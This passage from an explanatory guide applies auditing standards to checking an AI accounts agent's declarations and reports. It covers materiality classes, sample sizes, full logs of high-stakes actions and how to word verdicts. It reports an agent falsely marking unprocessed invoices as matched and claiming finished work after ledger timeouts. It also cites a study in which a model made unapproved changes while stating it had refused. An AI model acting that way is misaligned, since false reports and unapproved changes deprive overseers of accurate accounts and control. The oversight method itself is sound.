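3. It materially departed from its declaration, or materially misreported its work, in fewer than 1% of runs.

The overseer can settle the first claim with the database's own log and the second with the mail server's log, but needs both logs to settle the third. The overseer also agrees on the decision rule with the company beforehand, as Zhao advises.

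### Which departures matter

Auditors call a misstatement *material* if it could influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Under the XRB's *ISA (NZ) 450* (2011), auditors list every misstatement they find except those that are "clearly trivial". A clearly trivial misstatement is far below the threshold for materiality, and if auditors are unsure whether one qualifies, they list it.

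Size isn't the only test. A small misstatement can be material if, for example, it hides a change in a trend or helps managers qualify for a bonus. The overseer sorts departures in a similar way:

| Class | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly trivial | A typing error in the email's subject line | Ignore |
| Minor | Emailing the list to a colleague who is entitled to see it | Record, but don't count towards the 1% |
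| Material | Reporting unprocessed invoices as matched | Count towards the 1% |
| Critical | Changing a supplier's bank details | One case refutes the first or second claim |

The overseer can add up the dollar value of missed exceptions, but has no common unit for adding a misdirected email to a missed invoice. The overseer still needs to review minor departures as a group, because 200 misdirected emails to the same colleague would be a pattern.

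*Agentic Distributional Regression* (2026) uses a similar distinction for agents that write statistical programs. Its audit found minor "conduct deviations" in 11 of 200 Sonnet 5.5 runs and 7 of 200 Opus 5.5 runs, and no "integrity breaches" in either set. But the researchers repeated some runs and counted only the ones they kept, so the audit doesn't show how often first attempts involved breaches. The accounts agent's overseer should also count abandoned and repeated runs.

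### How many runs to check

The overseer can test the third claim on a random sample. If the agent materially departs in a share *p* of runs, the chance that *n* randomly chosen runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The overseer wants this chance to be no more than 5% if the true rate is 1%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

If 299 randomly selected runs contain no material departure, the overseer can report a material departure rate under 1% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1% or more, a sample this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the rate is under 1%, which would also depend on what the overseer knew beforehand.

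| Result of the sample | Upper bound on the rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 59 runs, no departures | 5% |
| 299 runs, no departures | 1% |
| 299 runs, no departures, but the check catches only 80% of them | 1.25% |
| 299 runs, one departure | 1.6% |
| 299 runs, two departures | 2.1% |

The third row reflects what auditors call *non-sampling risk*, which includes failing to recognise a departure in a run they have checked. If the check catches 80% of departures, a clean sample shows only that the rate of detectable departures is under 1%, so the true rate could be up to 1%/0.8 = 1.25%. The overseer would need 373 clean runs to bring that limit back down to 1%. To estimate the check's catch rate, the overseer could plant known departures in copies of old runs, much as Zhao suggests for testing claim checks. But this won't reveal kinds of departure that nobody thought to plant.

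An overseer who finds one departure in the first 299 runs may be tempted to extend the sample to 473, since one departure in 473 runs would also support the 1% claim. That gives the agent a second chance to pass. An agent with a true departure rate of 1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The number of runs in the quarter hardly affects these figures. The same 299 would be enough for three million runs, and for 3,000 the exact number is about 284. How the overseer chooses the runs matters more. Under the XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530* (2011), auditors need evidence that the list they sample from is complete. The overseer therefore takes the list of runs from the model provider's usage records, because a harness that lost a run would also leave it off its own list. A random number generator then picks the runs. Neighbouring runs tend to resemble each other, so checking a single block,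 such as the first week of April, would be easier but would rarely support a conclusion about the whole quarter.

If the provider had updated the model in May, the overseer would have to sample the runs before and after the update separately, because it couldn't project a result from one group to the other. For the same reason, it can't project the audit's result to runs in July. *ASSERT* (2026) points out that drawing more transcripts makes an estimate more precise only for the population the audit sampled, and that extending the estimate to other use needs a separate argument.

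### Checking every high-stakes action

Small random samples are good at finding common failures but not rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if a quarter of audits would fail, 17 random ones have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. But if the accounts agent changed a supplier's bank details in one run out of 3,000, a random sample of 299 runs would miss it 90% of the time. The overseer would have to check 2,850 runs for a 95% chance of finding it.

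A rate under 1% may also be far too high. It allows up to 29 bad runs in the quarter, and if each one sent $40,000 to the wrong account, the company would lose $1.16 million.

Testing the agent once before deployment doesn't solve this. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models repeatedly on 20 business tasks and compared the database before and after each run to find irreversible changes outside the task. No model did damage in every run of any task. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single test of the task would miss the problem 84% of the time, and it would take about 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Khurdi designed the tasks to produce intermediate rates like this, so the results don't show how common damage is in ordinary work, but they do support the recommendation to check every run at the point where the agent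 commits a change.

The study also found that in 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made a change without the required approval while stating that it had refused. The benchmark's original success check looked only at the fields named in the goal, so in the main test of three models it passed 18 of the 20 runs that did damage on this task. Khurdi's own severity scale rated a run that wrongly reassigned 189 cases as "low", because the scale grades the type of change and not the number of records. An overseer who borrows a severity scale should check it for gaps like that.

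For the accounts agent, a full check takes little effort. The IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025) notes that auditors can use automated tools to test every item in a population. One query of the database log lists every change to bank details, every payment approval and every deletion in the quarter, and none came from the agent. The overseer also confirms that the log covers changes made through import files, so the first claim is supported.

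Finding a fraudulent payment in July would still be too late to stop it. As well as checking the log, the company should block such actions or require a person to approve them.

### An email to the deputy controller

The overseer compares the 299 sampled runs with the database and mail server logs, in both directions. Three runs need a closer look.

On 14 May, the agent declared that it would email the exceptions to the controller and nobody else, then sent them to the deputy controller. The agent disclosed this in its final report and explained that the controller's automatic reply had named the deputy as a stand-in. The harness's log contains that reply.

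The agent departed from its declaration, but the overseer had already classed emails to entitled colleagues as minor departures, so this one doesn't count towards the 1%. If the overseer had made that rule after hearing the explanation, it would have been much too easy to excuse the agent.

The email fits an agent that was determined to get the list to whoever was in charge. But the declaration didn't predict what the agent would do, and the agent could have amended the declaration before sending the email. The final report was accurate, so the overseer has no reason yet to trust the agent's other statements less.

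### An hour of missing mail logs

The IT team lost the mail server's log for 14:00 to 15:00 on 11 June while moving files. The agent did four runs in that hour, and one is in the sample.

When auditors can't carry out a planned check, they look for the evidence elsewhere. Here, the overseer finds the exceptions list in the controller's mailbox, which shows that the agent sent the declared email but doesn't rule out that it sent others. The overseer therefore can't determine whether this run complied.

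The sampling standard is stricter than that verdict. Under the XRB text, auditors must count a sampled item as a deviation if they can't check it by any suitable means, for example because someone lost the documents. The overseer should do the same when calculating the rate, since otherwise losing records would improve the agent's score. But the report shouldn't state that the agent emailed an outsider.

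The gap provides no evidence about the agent's intentions and no reason to doubt its other statements, because the IT team lost everyone's logs for that hour. The gap would matter if the agent or the team running it could have deleted the log.

Counting this run leaves one departure in 299 and an upper bound of about 1.6%, so the sample no longer supports the third claim.

### A false report of finished work

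On 3 June, the agent declared that it would match all 52 invoices in a batch. The overseer rechecked a few by hand and found that one marked "matched" had no order. According to the database log, the ledger had timed out after the agent opened 38 of the orders. The agent then changed the status of the other 14 invoices to "matched" and reported, "All 52 invoices matched, two exceptions sent."

The agent departed materially from its declaration and filed a false report. The departure doesn't show that the declaration was insincere, because the agent worked through 38 invoices before the ledger failed and probably intended to finish the task. The false report is harder to excuse, because the message log shows that the model received the error before it changed the statuses, so it had the information it needed to report honestly. The records don't establish whether it was strategically deceiving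 the overseer or had learned in training to produce reports that look successful.

The overseer now has to reconsider evidence accepted earlier. ISA 240 requires this when an auditor finds a misstatement due to fraud, and it applies to managers' statements and to other evidence the auditor already has. The overseer hasn't established fraud, but ISA 580 calls for a similar reassessment when a contradiction remains unexplained. Here it has several consequences:

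- The overseer had used the "matched" status to confirm that the agent processed the invoices in the other 298 runs. The agent writes that status, so the overseer repeats the check using the database's log of opened records, and finds no more cases.
- The automatic reply that explained the email to the deputy came from the harness's log. The overseer looks for it in the mail server's log and finds it, so the innocent explanation stands.
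- In earlier quarters, the company may have accepted false reports after similar timeouts, so the overseer rechecks those runs.

The conclusion about bank details doesn't change, because it never depended on anything the agent wrote.

The overseer can't yet dismiss the false report as a one-off caused by a faulty ledger. Under the XRB text, auditors may treat a deviation as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra work has made them highly certain that it doesn't represent the rest. More often, they look for a feature that the deviations share and check every item that has it. The ledger timed out in 60 runs that quarter, so the overseer checks all 60 and finds the same false report in 9.

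The overseer then draws another 299 random runs from those without a timeout and finds no material departures. The first sample included 293 runs without a timeout, so the overseer has now checked 592 and counted one departure (the run with the missing mail log). That gives an upper bound of about 0.8% on their departure rate. The bound is slightly optimistic because the overseer decided to split the runs and extend the sample after seeing the first results.

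The bound for the whole quarter is still too high. Up to 0.8% of the 2,940 runs without a timeout, or about 23, plus the 9 false reports makes 32, just over 1% of 3,000. The third claim holds only with an exception for timeouts.

### What the declarations are good for

How far the company can use the agent's declarations depends on what a false one would cost.

| Stake | As a guide to where to look | As support for other evidence | As the only evidence |
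|---|---|---|---|
| Low: the order in which the agent processes invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes, if mistakes are easy to undo and the agent has a good record on this task |
| Medium: a complete list of exceptions | Yes | Yes, if independent records cover the same point | No |
| High: bank details, payments, data leaving the company | Yes, but never to rule anything out | Only on what the agent was set on doing; the records must settle what it did | Never |

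An overseer can use a declaration as a guide as long as it is specific. If the agent declares that it will email the controller, the overseer knows which mailbox to open first. But the overseer still has to check the bank details, even though the declaration doesn't mention them.

To support other evidence, the declaration must also predate the action, and the overseer must know how often the agent keeps to such declarations. In the 3 June run, for example, the declaration and the 38 opened orders together suggest more strongly than either would alone that the agent was trying to do the whole batch.

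The company should rely on a declaration without other evidence only where it could tolerate being wrong. It should stop doing so when the model changes, and for any kind of work in which the agent has made a false report. The company now needs to check every report of finished work that the accounts agent makes after a timeout, even for a small batch.

### Wording the conclusions

When auditors can't give a clean opinion, the XRB's *ISA (NZ) 705 (Revised)* (2015) gives them three alternatives. The choice depends on whether they found a misstatement or lacked evidence, and on whether the effects are *pervasive*, which broadly means spread through the accounts or affecting a large part of them.

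| Auditor's opinion | When the auditor gives it | Nearest conclusion about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Enough evidence and no material misstatement | Supported |
| Qualified | A misstatement or gap in the evidence that is, or could be, material but not pervasive | Supported with a stated exception |
| Adverse | A misstatement that is material and pervasive | Contradicted |
| Disclaimer | A gap in the evidence whose effects could be material and pervasive | Undecidable |

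The match isn't exact, because an audit opinion covers a whole set of accounts and the overseer judges one claim at a time.

For the first claim, the overseer could write:

> The verdict is **supported**. The agent did not change a supplier's bank details, approve a payment or delete a ledger entry in any of its 3,000 runs from 1 April to 30 June. The overseer checked every entry for these actions in the database's log, which neither the agent nor its harness can edit. This conclusion does not rely on the agent's statements.

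The third claim needs a qualified conclusion:

> The verdict is **qualified**. With 95% confidence, the agent materially departed from its declaration or misreported its work in fewer than 1% of runs without a ledger timeout. This bound comes from 592 randomly chosen runs and assumes that the check recognises every such departure. In 9 of the 60 runs with a timeout, the agent marked unprocessed invoices as matched and reported that it had finished, so its reports of finished work after a timeout are not reliable. The records do not establish why it did this.

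Auditors also write "except for" in a qualified opinion. The XRB text rules out "subject to" as too weak and unclear. It requires auditors to describe the problem and, where practicable, quantify it. An overseer who wrote "satisfactory, subject to some ledger issues" would hide the nine false reports.

The missing hour of mail logs prevents a verdict on the second claim:

> The verdict is **undecidable** because the overseer cannot determine whether the agent emailed anyone outside the company. The surviving mail logs show no such email, but the log for 14:00 to 15:00 on 11 June is missing, and the agent ran four times in that hour. A complete log would settle the question. This verdict is not a finding that the agent sent such an email.

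An auditor would probably give a qualified opinion here, because a gap of four runs in 3,000 is unlikely to be pervasive. When evidence is missing, the standard wording is "except for the possible effects of" the matter, so readers know that the auditor hasn't found anything wrong. The overseer could similarly report that the agent sent no outside email in the other 2,996 runs. That finding is useful but narrower than the claim the company asked about, and the agent could have sent a supplier list to a competitor during the four unchecked runs.
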